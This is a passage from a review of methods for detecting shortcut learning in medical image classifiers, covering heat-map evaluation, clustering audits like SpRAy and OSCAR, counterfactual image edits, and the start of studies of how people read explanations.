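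TCAV detected that the models relied on the tag or the stripes when the researchers supplied that cue as a concept, and it seemed less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. It did not detect the blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for spurious and normal models were too similar to tell apart. TCAV can therefore confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a visible cue, but checking medically sensible concepts will not expose a shortcut that is not among them.

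Software can propose the concepts instead. Automatic Concept Extraction (ACE) does this by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms, which isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The other approach, influence functions, ranks the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a particular test image. When a spurious model was given a marked test image, more of the top-ranked training images also had the mark. A person would still have to choose a marked test image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common. The ranking can even make a spurious model look better, because the marked training images all belong to one class. A common quality measure, the share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class, improved when the model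 was spurious.

### Using a classifier to read the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between different kinds of explanation. To show this, they made artificial heat maps of known quality. Perfect maps and pure noise scored almost the same, with known-signal values of 1.000 and 0.965 and cause-for-concern values of 0.991 and 0.996, respectively.

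The objection is reasonable, but this example probably exaggerates the problem. Adebayo and colleagues had measured a similarity of less than 0.00023 between two images of random noise, so the groups must have calculated or scaled SSIM differently.

Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, each with different starting parameters. They then trained a classifier on heat maps from 70 models in each group to recognise which group a map came from, and tested it on maps from the other 30 in each group. The classifier's accuracy in this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

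The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss, measured in bits, is

loss = 1 − D_JS(maps of clean models, maps of biased models).

D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two groups of maps have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions do not overlap. The loss was difficult to estimate, so the researchers reported accuracy instead. They tested integrated gradients on two collections of simple computer-generated images, dSprites and 3dshapes.

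| Planted cue | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 80% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 98.7% |

The maps contained information about whether a model relied on the cue, even when the cue was spread over the whole image. For 3dshapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time on images that lacked the cue and came from classes the researchers had never marked, although people could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those maps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain useful information that people cannot perceive.

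This is consistent with the finding that heat maps fail to alert a developer, but it suggests that part of the problem is how people read the maps, and that software might do better. However, the experiment is a weaker test of unknown shortcuts than the paper's title implies, because the researchers trained each classifier on maps of models with the same cue as the test models. A developer who had 70 models with the right shortcut would already know what to look for. The experiment does not show whether a classifier trained on maps of models that rely on squares would recognise a model that relies on noise.

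The large difference between the two collections is another reason for caution, since both are far simpler than X-rays. However, the accuracies are for single maps, and a developer might get a more reliable result by combining the classifier's predictions for many images from the same model.

### Three artefacts in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted more realistic artefacts in CheXpert X-rays and trained models to detect an enlarged heart. The artefacts were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those caused by foreign material in the path of the beam, and a slanted dark area at the bottom of the image, similar to a fault in many CheXpert images. The researchers added one type of artefact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased images and to none of the healthy ones.

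The test images had the same share of artefacts, so the AUC rose with that share and was almost 1 at 100%. As with hospitals A and B, the worst models would have scored highest on an internal test.

Sun and colleagues used two measures. The first, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that are among the top tenth of pixels in the heat map:

CS = |C ∩ T| / |C|.

C is the set of pixels that the artefact changed, and T is the set of pixels with the highest values in the map. A map of random values would have a CS of about 0.1. The second measure is the correlation between maps of the same X-ray with and without the artefact. The correlation should be low if the model relies on the artefact, because the explanation should change when the prediction does. For both measures, the researchers used only images where adding the artefact changed the model's prediction, up to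 100 per test.

They applied five explanation methods to a standard network, a ResNet50: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates counterfactual images. They compared these with Attri-Net, a model that makes a map for each disease and calculates the diagnosis from that map with a simple formula. The map is therefore a step in the calculation, whereas the other methods try to explain a network after training.

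SHAP and Attri-Net did best overall, while the gradient methods did poorly. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but poor at finding the bright lines, probably because the version the researchers used scores whole patches of the image, which can cover a small tag completely but fit a long, thin line badly. In the examples they examined, only Attri-Net showed the lines in a way a person could understand.

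Attri-Net cannot be used to check an existing network, because its maps explain only its own diagnoses. Its maps highlighted signs of an enlarged heart as well as the artefact, while SHAP, applied to a different network, tended to highlight only the artefact. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two networks may have made their decisions differently, in which case both sets of maps could be right.

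The researchers conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can "reliably identify faulty model behavior". This claim is too strong for unknown shortcuts, because confounder sensitivity requires the exact location of the artefact and the correlation requires a copy of each image without it. A developer with both copies could compare the model's outputs directly, which is how the researchers selected their test images. The experiment shows that some maps highlight the right pixels, but it didn't test whether anyone could discover the artefact from the maps.

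Adebayo and colleagues found guided backpropagation the best method for a known tag, but Sun and colleagues found that it had similar confounder sensitivity whether or not the training data had made the model rely on the artefact. These results seem to conflict mainly because the researchers compared different things. A method that highlights every tag will do very well if researchers test it only on models that use the tag. Guided backpropagation also had the highest false-alarm values on X-rays in the 2022 study, which suggests the same problem. A tag consists mostly of sharp edges, so this fits the 2018 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, in which the method's maps looked like the output of an edge detector.

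Guided backpropagation was somewhat sensitive to the model, however. On hand X-rays, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.61 for those that did not. A developer who could compare maps from both kinds of model might notice the difference, but someone looking at one map would see the tag highlighted whether or not the model relied on it.

### Synthetic brains with a planted change of shape

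Many natural cues are part of the anatomy, which makes them harder to recognise than a tag. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) planted anatomical cues using a tool called SimBA (Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images). SimBA starts from an image of an average brain and deforms it in ways measured from real MRI scans. One deformation makes each synthetic patient different, another represents the disease, and a third acts as the shortcut.

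The researchers generated 2,002 three-dimensional scans, about half of them diseased. The disease changed the shape of the left insular cortex, a region deep in the side of the brain. They added the shortcut to 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones. In one version of the dataset, the shortcut was next to the diseased region, and in another it was on the opposite side of the brain. A third version contained the same synthetic patients without the shortcut. The researchers trained networks with identical starting parameters on each version, so any difference between the networks had to come from the shortcut.

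With the shortcut near the diseased region, the network detected 94% of diseased patients who had the planted change and 74% of those who did not. It gave false alarms for 27% of healthy patients with the change and 8% of those without it. Without the shortcut, both gaps were about one percentage point. Average accuracy was 88% with the shortcut and 85% without it.

Stanley and colleagues made SmoothGrad maps of correctly classified scans and averaged them over ten images from each group. The maps highlighted the planted region as well as the disease. When the researchers measured the highlighting in each brain region, the planted region had higher values than it did for the network trained without the shortcut. This shortcut was a subtle change in anatomy, which is a harder test for the maps than a tag.

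The maps also reflected how well different corrections worked. Giving rare combinations of disease and shortcut more weight in training almost eliminated the error gaps, and the planted region's values in the maps returned to about the level of the unbiased network. Another correction, called unlearning, changed the network until a classifier could no longer use the network's internal values to predict which scans had the shortcut. After unlearning, a gap of 12 percentage points in detected disease remained when the shortcut was near the diseased region, and the maps still highlighted that region more strongly than they did for the unbiased network.

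In this case, the heat maps were a better guide to whether the network relied on the shortcut than the test of encoding was. The network's internal values probably still contained the shortcut, and a newly trained classifier might have found it. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the shortcut and the disease may have been too similar for the method to separate them completely.

These results depended on having a second version of every brain without the shortcut, so the researchers knew how the maps should have looked. No such version exists for real patients, and without it a radiologist might accept a highlighted region next to the diseased one as part of the disease. The study also used only one type of network and shortcuts confined to one region. Stanley and colleagues did not design the planted changes to resemble real demographic groups, and they caution against applying the results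 directly to models trained on real patients.

### Later tests

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, planted four cues in medical data: a dark ring like the edge of a microscope's view in melanoma images, a timestamp in endoscopy images of disease, extra brightness in chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, and static noise in heart-rhythm recordings. The image models were much less accurate when the researchers added the cue to images from every class, which confirmed that the models relied on it.

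The researchers found all four cues, but they needed several tools, including the clustering of heat maps, and a person had to examine the results. Tools that look for unusual behaviour could miss a strong cue such as the timestamp, because the model used it so often that it no longer looked unusual. The tools' performance also depended on the shape of the cue. The maps highlighted only the border of the ring, so they overlapped little with its full area. The researchers considered the extra brightness impossible to locate on a heat map, as in the earlier example of a model that measures exposure.

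The heat maps located the timestamp best when they came from the middle layers of a network, and the ring when they came from earlier layers. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, likewise found that local and diffuse shortcuts affected the layers of a network differently. They planted noise and squares in medical images to test a method of preventing shortcuts rather than to test heat maps. Still, both studies suggest that a method that uses a single layer, as Grad-CAM usually does, will work better for some shortcuts than for others.

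The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for unknown cues. It describes a model that learned to recognise cars by a 5 × 5 pixel white square in the corner of the picture. The table shows how often the heat map peaked in that corner.

| Method | Pictures with the square | Pictures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient (saliency) | 96% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 100% | 92% |

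The maps often highlighted the corner even when it contained no square, so a developer who had never seen a marked picture might wonder why an ordinary corner mattered so much. Adebayo and colleagues' cause-for-concern measure represents this situation, but they did not test Grad-CAM. The example is also unusually easy, because the square was always in the same place and real pictures of cars seldom have anything important in the corner.

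Other recent experiments varied how often the cue appeared in training to see whether the explanation changed with the model's reliance on it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in small photographs and measured what share of the most highlighted pixels fell inside it. That share rose as the patch became more common in the training data. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tested explanations based on concepts instead of pixels. The importance given to real concepts should have fallen as a planted shortcut became more reliable. The paper's own method followed this pattern on two collections of everyday images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82, but none of three variants of an older method did so consistently. Both tests are useful because they include models that rely only partly on the shortcut, but neither used medical images.

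### From planted cues to natural ones

A failure to show a planted cue is usually more informative than a success. If a method does not show a background blur that changes most of a model's predictions, there is little reason to expect it to show a natural difference in sharpness between two hospitals, which probably has a smaller effect. Success is harder to generalise because most planted cues are small, have clear edges and predict the label almost perfectly. Researchers also tend to plant them one at a time in images where they do not overlap with the disease.

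Natural shortcuts can also depend on combinations of features. For example, a tag might affect a model's score only in images from one scanner. An experiment with one tag would not show how an explanation method handles such combinations. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) tested ten heat-map methods on synthetic images that required models to use cues in simple or more complex ways, such as identifying a letter from two boxes. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the methods often highlighted irrelevant features even in the simple settings.

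Some natural cues may be easier to find than planted ones. For example, a doctor can recognise a pacemaker and explain why it appears with heart disease. However, *Mask of Truth* warns that maps of single images may miss scanner noise. Researchers cannot plant traces of race because they do not know what the cue is. SimBA comes closest by changing anatomy, but it changes only one region, and traces of race are not confined to one region.

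A developer can still use a planted shortcut to check an explanation method on their own data. If they suspect that two scanners differ in contrast, they can add a similar difference to images from one scanner, train several models that rely on it to different degrees, and test whether readers who do not know about the change can find it from the maps. They also need models that ignore the change, to measure false alarms. If the readers miss the planted difference, finding nothing suspicious in the original model's maps is not evidence that the model ignores the scanner.

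## Audits that compare many heat maps or edit the images

Someone who reads heat maps one at a time may never open the few that show a shortcut, or may open them and not recognise it. Two kinds of audit are meant to address this problem. In one, software compares the heat maps of hundreds or thousands of images. In the other, a generative model edits the images, and the auditor records how the diagnostic model's output changes. Several of these audits work only if the auditor can name the shortcut in advance, although some developers present such audits as ways to find unsuspected shortcuts.

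### Sorting heat maps into groups

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heat maps by similarity. The software makes a heat map for every image in one class, often shrinks the maps, and measures how alike each pair is. Delzer and Bender give a common measure:

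s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²).

Here h_i and h_j are the pixel values of two maps, and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the maps become more different. Two identical maps have a similarity of 1. The software links each map to its nearest neighbours, then looks for groups of maps with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. Each group may represent a different way in which the model recognises the class. A person then has to look at the images in each group and work out what they have in common.

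Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on 9,963 everyday photographs. For a classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag, SpRAy sorted the heat maps into four groups. The maps highlighted horses and riders in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, the tag in upright pictures in a third, and the tag in wide pictures in the fourth. The researchers had already found the tag by reading individual maps, so this tested SpRAy on a known problem.

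The discovery came from a neural network trained on the same photographs. The researchers had read its maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with aeroplanes. SpRAy then showed several distinct groups of aeroplane maps, one of which highlighted the padding, the filler that software adds at the borders to make a picture square. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. This is good evidence that comparing maps can expose an overlooked cue, although this cue suited the method well because it always lay at the border.

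The tag's two groups show a weakness of SpRAy. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that SpRAy compares maps position by position, so a cue whose position varies, such as a ruler beside a mole in a skin photograph, can end up in several groups. Their method uses software to outline named objects and averages the heat inside each one. When they placed watermarks in random corners of zebra pictures, the watermark had the highest average of any object, 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane. But the method can only measure objects that the software is set up to outline, and they tested it only on photographs.

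Another remedy is to cluster a model's internal values, weighted by how much they contribute to the diagnosis, instead of its pixel heat maps. Pahde and colleagues compared both methods on a melanoma classifier. Clustering the heat maps grouped the images with a planted dark ring, which was always in the same place, but spread the images with rulers across clusters. Clustering the internal values also grouped the images with rulers.

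*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets by projecting the results onto a flat chart, where images with similar heat maps lie close together. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates the horse analysis with such charts and notes that the most useful projection and clustering methods depend on the problem. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut therefore has to try several of each.

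Delzer and Bender also tested whether SpRAy could identify which images contain a known cue. They used small datasets in which the cue almost always accompanied one class, as it might in medical data, and found that SpRAy performed poorly with complex cues and very uneven groups. A likely reason is that if nearly every diseased image contains the cue, few images are left to form a contrasting group.

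### From a group of images to a concept vector

Once a person has recognised an artefact in a group of images, Pahde and colleagues use concept activation vectors, the same kind that TCAV uses, to find it elsewhere in the dataset. In the simplest version, which Delzer and Bender describe, the vector is the average of the internal values for images with the artefact minus the average for images without it:

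v = mean(a | artefact) − mean(a | no artefact).

All the images should come from the same class. The artefact correlates with the disease, so if the classes were mixed, the vector would partly represent the disease. Pahde and colleagues instead obtain v from a linear classifier, as TCAV does. Each new image then gets a score, s = v · a, and a person checks the images with the highest scores.

The researchers tried this with rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays. Some of the highest-scoring images contained a ruler or pacemaker that the original labelling had missed. The auditor can correct these labels, recalculate the vector and search again. An auditor can thus start with a few examples and build the kind of record that a dataset audit such as G-AUDIT needs and often lacks.

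Software cannot determine whether an unusual group reflects an artefact or a rare but valid sign of disease. One group of internal values in the melanoma classifier responded to a bluish tint. The camera or lighting can cause such a tint, but dermatologists also treat some blue areas as a sign of melanoma. Pahde and colleagues therefore want medical experts to inspect the groups and choose which concepts the model should unlearn.

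A shortcut can be difficult to remove even after it is found. One correction changes a model's internal values only when the concept vector detects the artefact. It was tested by adding cues to images from every class. After the correction, accuracy on endoscopy images was 97% when they were clean and 92% when they had a timestamp. Accuracy on skin images was 87% when they were clean and 60% when they had the dark ring, so the melanoma model still relied heavily on the ring. Corrections can also damage valid concepts that the model represents similarly to the artefact.

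### Comparing the heat maps of three models

A person can recognise a ruler in a group of images, but not the traces of a patient's sex in a brain scan. Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations) for cues that people cannot see. Instead of asking a person to interpret the maps, it compares the maps of three models:

- the audited model, which predicts the disease
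- an attribute model, which predicts the patient's sex from the same kind of image
- a reference model, which predicts the disease but whose training data had similar disease rates in men and women

The software makes a heat map of every test image for each model and divides all the maps into the same regions. It ranks the regions of each map by average heat, then takes each region's median rank across all the images. This produces one list per model of the regions it generally weights most.

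The audited model and the attribute model might have similar lists simply because both highlight the chest and ignore the background. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the reference model's list can explain, using a partial correlation:

ρ_AS·R = (ρ_AS − ρ_AR ρ_SR) / √[(1 − ρ_AR²)(1 − ρ_SR²)].

A, S and R stand for the audited, attribute and reference models, and ρ_AS is the ordinary correlation between the lists of A and S. Suppose the audited model's list correlates at 0.7 with the reference model's, and the attribute model's list at 0.6. If the audited and attribute models' lists correlate at 0.5, the partial correlation is only 0.14, so the reference model explains most of the similarity. If they correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.67, so the audited model shares a pattern with the attribute model that recognising the disease does not seem to require. OSCAR also calculates how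 much each region contributes to the partial correlation and maps the result.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models with a strong planted correlation between sex and disease. In the audited model's chest X-rays, 99.5% of the women and 0.5% of the men had fluid around the lung. In its brain scans, 96% of the men's scans and 1% of the women's came from people with Alzheimer's disease. The partial correlation on the X-rays was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. On the brain scans, it was 0.89. The X-ray partial correlation fell towards zero when the researchers made the training data more balanced.

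Over the same range of training data, the AUC for predicting sex from the first X-ray network's internal values changed only from 0.924 to 0.909. OSCAR therefore tracked the model's reliance on sex much better than a test of whether the model encoded sex did.

The evidence that OSCAR finds the right regions is weaker. The researchers used its maps to reduce the influence of the suspected regions inside the model and increase that of the regions associated with the task. If the maps were right, accuracy should have risen for the worst-off group, such as men with fluid around the lung. In a test on face photographs, it rose from 21% to 75% for one network. On chest X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for another. Achara and colleagues suggest that fluid does not always appear in the same place and that the traces of sex are spread out, in which case no map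 of regions could separate fluid from sex well.

The statistical test may also overstate the certainty of the results. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times to measure how often chance produces an equally strong correlation, which treats each region as independent evidence. But the researchers mostly used Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps give neighbouring regions similar values.

An auditor may not need OSCAR to detect the problem, because OSCAR requires a label for each patient's sex, and with those labels the auditor can compare error rates directly. An accuracy of 26% in one group is already a clear warning. OSCAR adds a possible location for the problem and some evidence that the error gap comes from traces of patients' sex. It also requires enough data to train a balanced reference model, which the researchers could only approximate for the brain scans. A hospital with such a model might prefer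 it to the audited one.

### Grouping images by shortcut pattern

A single map for a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the partial correlation separately for each image. This produces a shortcut map, which shows what the audited model shares with the attribute model, and a task map, which shows what it shares with the reference model. Non-negative matrix factorisation then describes each image as a mixture of a few recurring patterns, eight in most of the experiments.

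For the medical datasets, the researchers made the disease correlate with sex in chest X-rays, with the medical centre in tissue slides, and with the source collection in skin images. On X-rays, the shortcut patterns lay mainly around the breast shadow or below the lungs, while the task patterns lay in the lungs. On tissue slides, both kinds of pattern were mostly diffuse.

The patterns helped predict where the models would make mistakes. The researchers measured the error rate of each pattern on half of the test images, then used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors. A hospital could use this kind of ranking to choose images for review if it had reliable diagnoses for the images used to measure the error rates.

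The researchers covered an eighth of each image to test whether the models relied on the highlighted regions. They measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst of four groups, such as women with the disease and men without it. The table gives the change in that gap, in percentage points, when they used the maps of the recurring patterns.

| Images | Network | Gap before | Change after hiding shortcut regions | Change after hiding random regions |
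|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Convolutional | 41.4 | −5.9 | −5.7 |
| Chest X-rays | Transformer | 36.9 | −7.3 | +23.2 |
| Tissue slides | Convolutional | 39.8 | +9.7 | +1.9 |
| Tissue slides | Transformer | 31.6 | +7.9 | +4.3 |
| Skin images | Convolutional | 25.0 | +2.2 | +15.2 |
| Skin images | Transformer | 38.2 | −3.7 | −1.5 |

Only the transformer results on chest X-rays clearly support the maps. For the convolutional network on X-rays, hiding random regions narrowed the gap about as much as hiding the supposed shortcut. On tissue slides, hiding the shortcut regions made the gap wider than hiding random ones did, as one would expect if the shortcut is the laboratory's stain, which affects the whole slide. Missingness bias may also have affected these results.

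Changing the transformer's internal values worked better than covering pixels. On chest X-rays, weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions narrowed the gap by 12.8 points and raised accuracy by 3.2 points. Repeatedly weakening the shortcut regions narrowed the gap by 20.3 points in total and barely changed accuracy. This suggests that the maps contain useful information about this model, although part of the gain may come from strengthening the task regions.

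Like OSCAR, the method handles one known attribute at a time and works best when the images are aligned. A pattern in the shortcut map does not always mark an area that the models weighted heavily, because a region can also contribute when both the audited model and the attribute model gave it less weight than expected.

### Editing an image until the diagnosis changes

A heat map can mark a bright region without showing whether the brightness matters. Editing the image can show this, because the change is visible and an auditor can measure how it affects the model's score. The edited images are called counterfactual images, and there are two main kinds of edit. An attribute edit changes one property of the patient or the scanner and is meant to leave everything else the same. In a prediction edit, the auditor searches for a small, realistic change that reverses the model's diagnosis.

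Many recent methods use a diffusion model, which is trained to generate realistic images by removing noise. To make a prediction edit, the software follows the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction of change that most affects the diagnosis. It passes the changes through the diffusion model to keep the image realistic. Without this step, the result is often an adversarial example, an image in which faint noise reverses the diagnosis but a person learns nothing from looking at it.

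Delzer and Bender also say that a useful prediction edit should be small, but that a person must be able to see and understand it. Ideally, it affects only one feature. The software should also produce several different edits of each image, because a model may rely on several cues. The method they used, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, blocks each direction of change after using it, so the next edit must alter something else. This could help in cases like the COVID-19 models, where removing the side markers left other shortcuts in place.

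One example is a classifier that distinguishes smiling from unsmiling faces, trained on photographs in which smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. One edit turned an unsmiling mouth into a smile. Another left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder, which revealed that the classifier was using the watermark as a shortcut. The method required no prior information about the watermark, but a person had to notice that it had changed.

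An expert can turn such observations into a measurement by judging, for each edited image, whether the true class changed along with the model's prediction. The share of edits that changed the true class is called the feedback accuracy. If a model changes its answer from "pneumothorax" to "healthy" after an edit, but a radiologist can still see air around the lung, the edit must have removed something other than the disease, perhaps a chest drain.

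Delzer and Bender also used these images to correct models, with a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation. It adds the edited images that fail the expert's check to the training data, with their correct labels. Of the correction methods they compared, this one improved performance on new data most consistently, and it did not require labels for the cue. However, the expert must judge every edited image. Researchers can use an unbiased model instead of the expert to run large experiments, but a hospital that already had such a model would have little need for the audit.

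The generator may also have learned the shortcut. If almost every pneumothorax in its training images came with a drain, it may remove the drain whenever it removes the pneumothorax. The edited image would then look realistic, but the change in score would not show whether the classifier had used the drain or the pneumothorax. DeGrave and colleagues had the same difficulty with their edited COVID-19 X-rays.

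### Testing whether race changes the diagnosis

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, turned attribute edits into a statistical test. They describe an image as

x = g(a, z),

where a is the patient's self-reported race, z is everything else that affects the image, and g is the unknown process that combines them. An encoder compresses the X-ray into a list of numbers, and a second network alters those numbers so that they reveal as little as possible about race. A diffusion model then generates Asian, Black and White versions of the X-ray. The audited model diagnoses each version, and a paired t-test checks whether its predictions depend on race by more than chance would explain.

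The researchers first tried the test on artificial numerical data instead of images, because they could then calculate the true effect of changing the attribute. They trained 1,000 simple classifiers and counted one as biased if changing the attribute changed its expected prediction in more than 20% of cases. The test rejected 96.1% of the biased classifiers and 22.0% of the others. Some of the others depended slightly on the attribute, so not all of those rejections were false alarms.

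Even so, an auditor should not treat a rejection as proof of serious bias. If 20 of 100 models were biased and the same rates held, the test would reject about 19 of the biased models and about 18 of the 80 unbiased ones, so only about half of the rejected models would be biased. With enough images, a t-test can also detect a difference too small to matter to any patient, so the auditor needs to know the effect size too.

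The journal version, *AI alignment in medical imaging*, reports similar results for chest X-rays, with 100 classifiers for each of two datasets. The test rejected 96.3% of the biased models on CheXpert and 95.7% on MIMIC-CXR. It also rejected 15.3% and 14.7% of the least biased models, respectively. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear because the researchers used the generator's own representation of the images to judge which models were biased. They had to do this because nobody knows how a real patient's X-ray would look if the patient were of another race. If the generator changed the size of the heart along with race, a model that correctly responded to the heart could look biased on both the test and the measure used to check it.

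The researchers checked the generator in several ways. A separate network recognised the intended race in 89% to 94% of the generated X-rays. Networks that distinguished two racial groups with an AUC of at least 0.96 on real images reached only 0.55 to 0.59 when one group consisted of converted images. Other networks could barely tell converted X-rays from real ones, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.58.

These checks show that the generator changed the traces of race and produced realistic images, but not that it left the signs of disease unchanged, which the test depends on most. The comparison of real and converted X-rays used only healthy patients. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the anatomy could make the test reject a fair model or accept an unfair one, and they recommend that radiologists examine the edited images.

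A rejection also does not show what the model responded to. The generator reproduces whatever accompanies race in its training data, which may include differences in how hospital staff took the X-rays as well as differences in patients' bodies. The test is still better evidence that a model relies on race than a test of whether the model encodes race.

### Which audits can find an unsuspected cue

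The audits differ in what they require before they start and in how much work they leave to people.

| Audit | What the auditor must have | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Heat maps that respond to the cue, and enough images with and without it | Work out what each group has in common |
| Heat averaged over named objects | Names for the objects, and software that can outline them | Decide which objects should not matter |
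| Concept vectors | Some images that contain the artefact | Confirm that it is an artefact and check the high-scoring images |
| OSCAR and shortcut groups | Attribute labels, a balanced training set and aligned images | Interpret the highlighted regions |
| Prediction edits | A trustworthy generator | Judge whether each edit changed the disease |
| Ma and colleagues' test | Attribute labels, and a generator that changes only the attribute | Check that the edits left the disease alone |

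OSCAR and the test by Ma and colleagues can reveal that a model relies on a recorded attribute nobody suspected, and OSCAR can also suggest an unexpected location. Neither can discover an attribute that nobody has recorded. An auditor could run both methods on every recorded attribute, as G-AUDIT does for datasets, but each attribute would need its own attribute model or generator. The 2026 paper by Achara and colleagues suggests first using software to find groups of images with high error rates, then testing the attributes those images share.

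SpRAy and image edits that change the prediction can start without a named cue, so they are better suited to finding cues nobody suspected. The strongest evidence for SpRAy is that it found the aeroplane padding, which people had missed when they read the heat maps. In medical data, Pahde and colleagues had planted some of the artefacts they found and already knew about others, such as the rulers and plasters in skin images, so their results are a weaker test of whether someone who doesn't know the artefact would recognise it.

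Comparing many heat maps can recover information that people cannot see in a single map. Cardozo and colleagues, for example, used classifiers to recover planted cues this way. But sorting thousands of maps will not reveal a cue, such as blur, if the heat-map method does not respond to it. Editing images to change the model's prediction avoids this limit because it does not use heat maps, but the image generator must be able to produce the relevant change.

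Traces of race are harder to name than blue padding or a bolder watermark, even after someone has pointed them out. If an edit reversed a diagnosis by changing such a trace, the auditor could measure the exact effect on the score. But a radiologist comparing the two X-rays might see only a slight difference in texture and be unable to tell whether it came from the patient's body, the scanner or the generator.

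## Experiments with people who read the explanations

Almost every method described so far requires a person to look at its output, such as a heat map, a group of similar images or an edited X-ray, so some experiments test the explanation and its reader together. The reader's job is either to audit the model or to diagnose a patient. A developer auditing a model wants to know whether it relies on a shortcut, can examine thousands of images, and can repair or reject the model. A clinician reading one case wants to know what is wrong with the patient, has little time, and can only accept or override the model's answer.

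### Recommending or rejecting a model

Adebayo and colleagues, who had found that heat maps of X-rays highlight a planted tag but also produce false alarms, asked 200 people to do the developer's job of judging models. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, but only 51 were researchers or practitioners in the field, and 52 were unfamiliar with it. The participants were not clinicians, and the models they judged classified dogs by breed.

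Participants saw a model's predictions, either alone or with one of three types of explanation: SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV's concept scores, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. Only some of the models relied on a planted shortcut. The researchers warned one group of participants about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

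| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

According to Adebayo and colleagues, participants conclusively rejected the biased models only when they had been warned and were shown TCAV. This is correct if rejection means a rating below 3, but some explanations also affected unwarned participants. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the biased models a median rating of 3 and the normal ones a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. A rating of 3 would not keep a biased model out of a hospital, but it might prompt a careful developer to investigate. The influential training images were less useful, because participants who saw them rated both kinds of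 model 3.

The medians are too coarse to support more detailed conclusions. Among warned participants who saw no explanation, the biased models had a higher median than the normal ones, which is hard to explain except by chance.

TCAV may have worked better after a warning because each of its scores is for a named concept. A reader who has heard about a text tag can check the score for tags, but with a heat map they must decide whether a highlighted corner matters. TCAV loses this advantage when the reader doesn't know about the cue.

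People can also struggle with explanations that are completely accurate. Adebayo and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) in which people looked for the mistakes of a model that predicted house prices. The model was a weighted sum, so its weights explained it fully, but participants still found it hard to identify the mistakes. They also describe an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) in which heat maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict how it would classify new images. A more faithful heat map would therefore solve only part of the problem.

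### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. It included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot work adequately. In an online survey, each clinician read descriptions of nine patients, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were causes of the respiratory failure.

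The clinicians judged two patients without help, six with estimates from an AI model and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The model was deliberately biased for three of the six. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI estimates and 231 to see the estimates alone.

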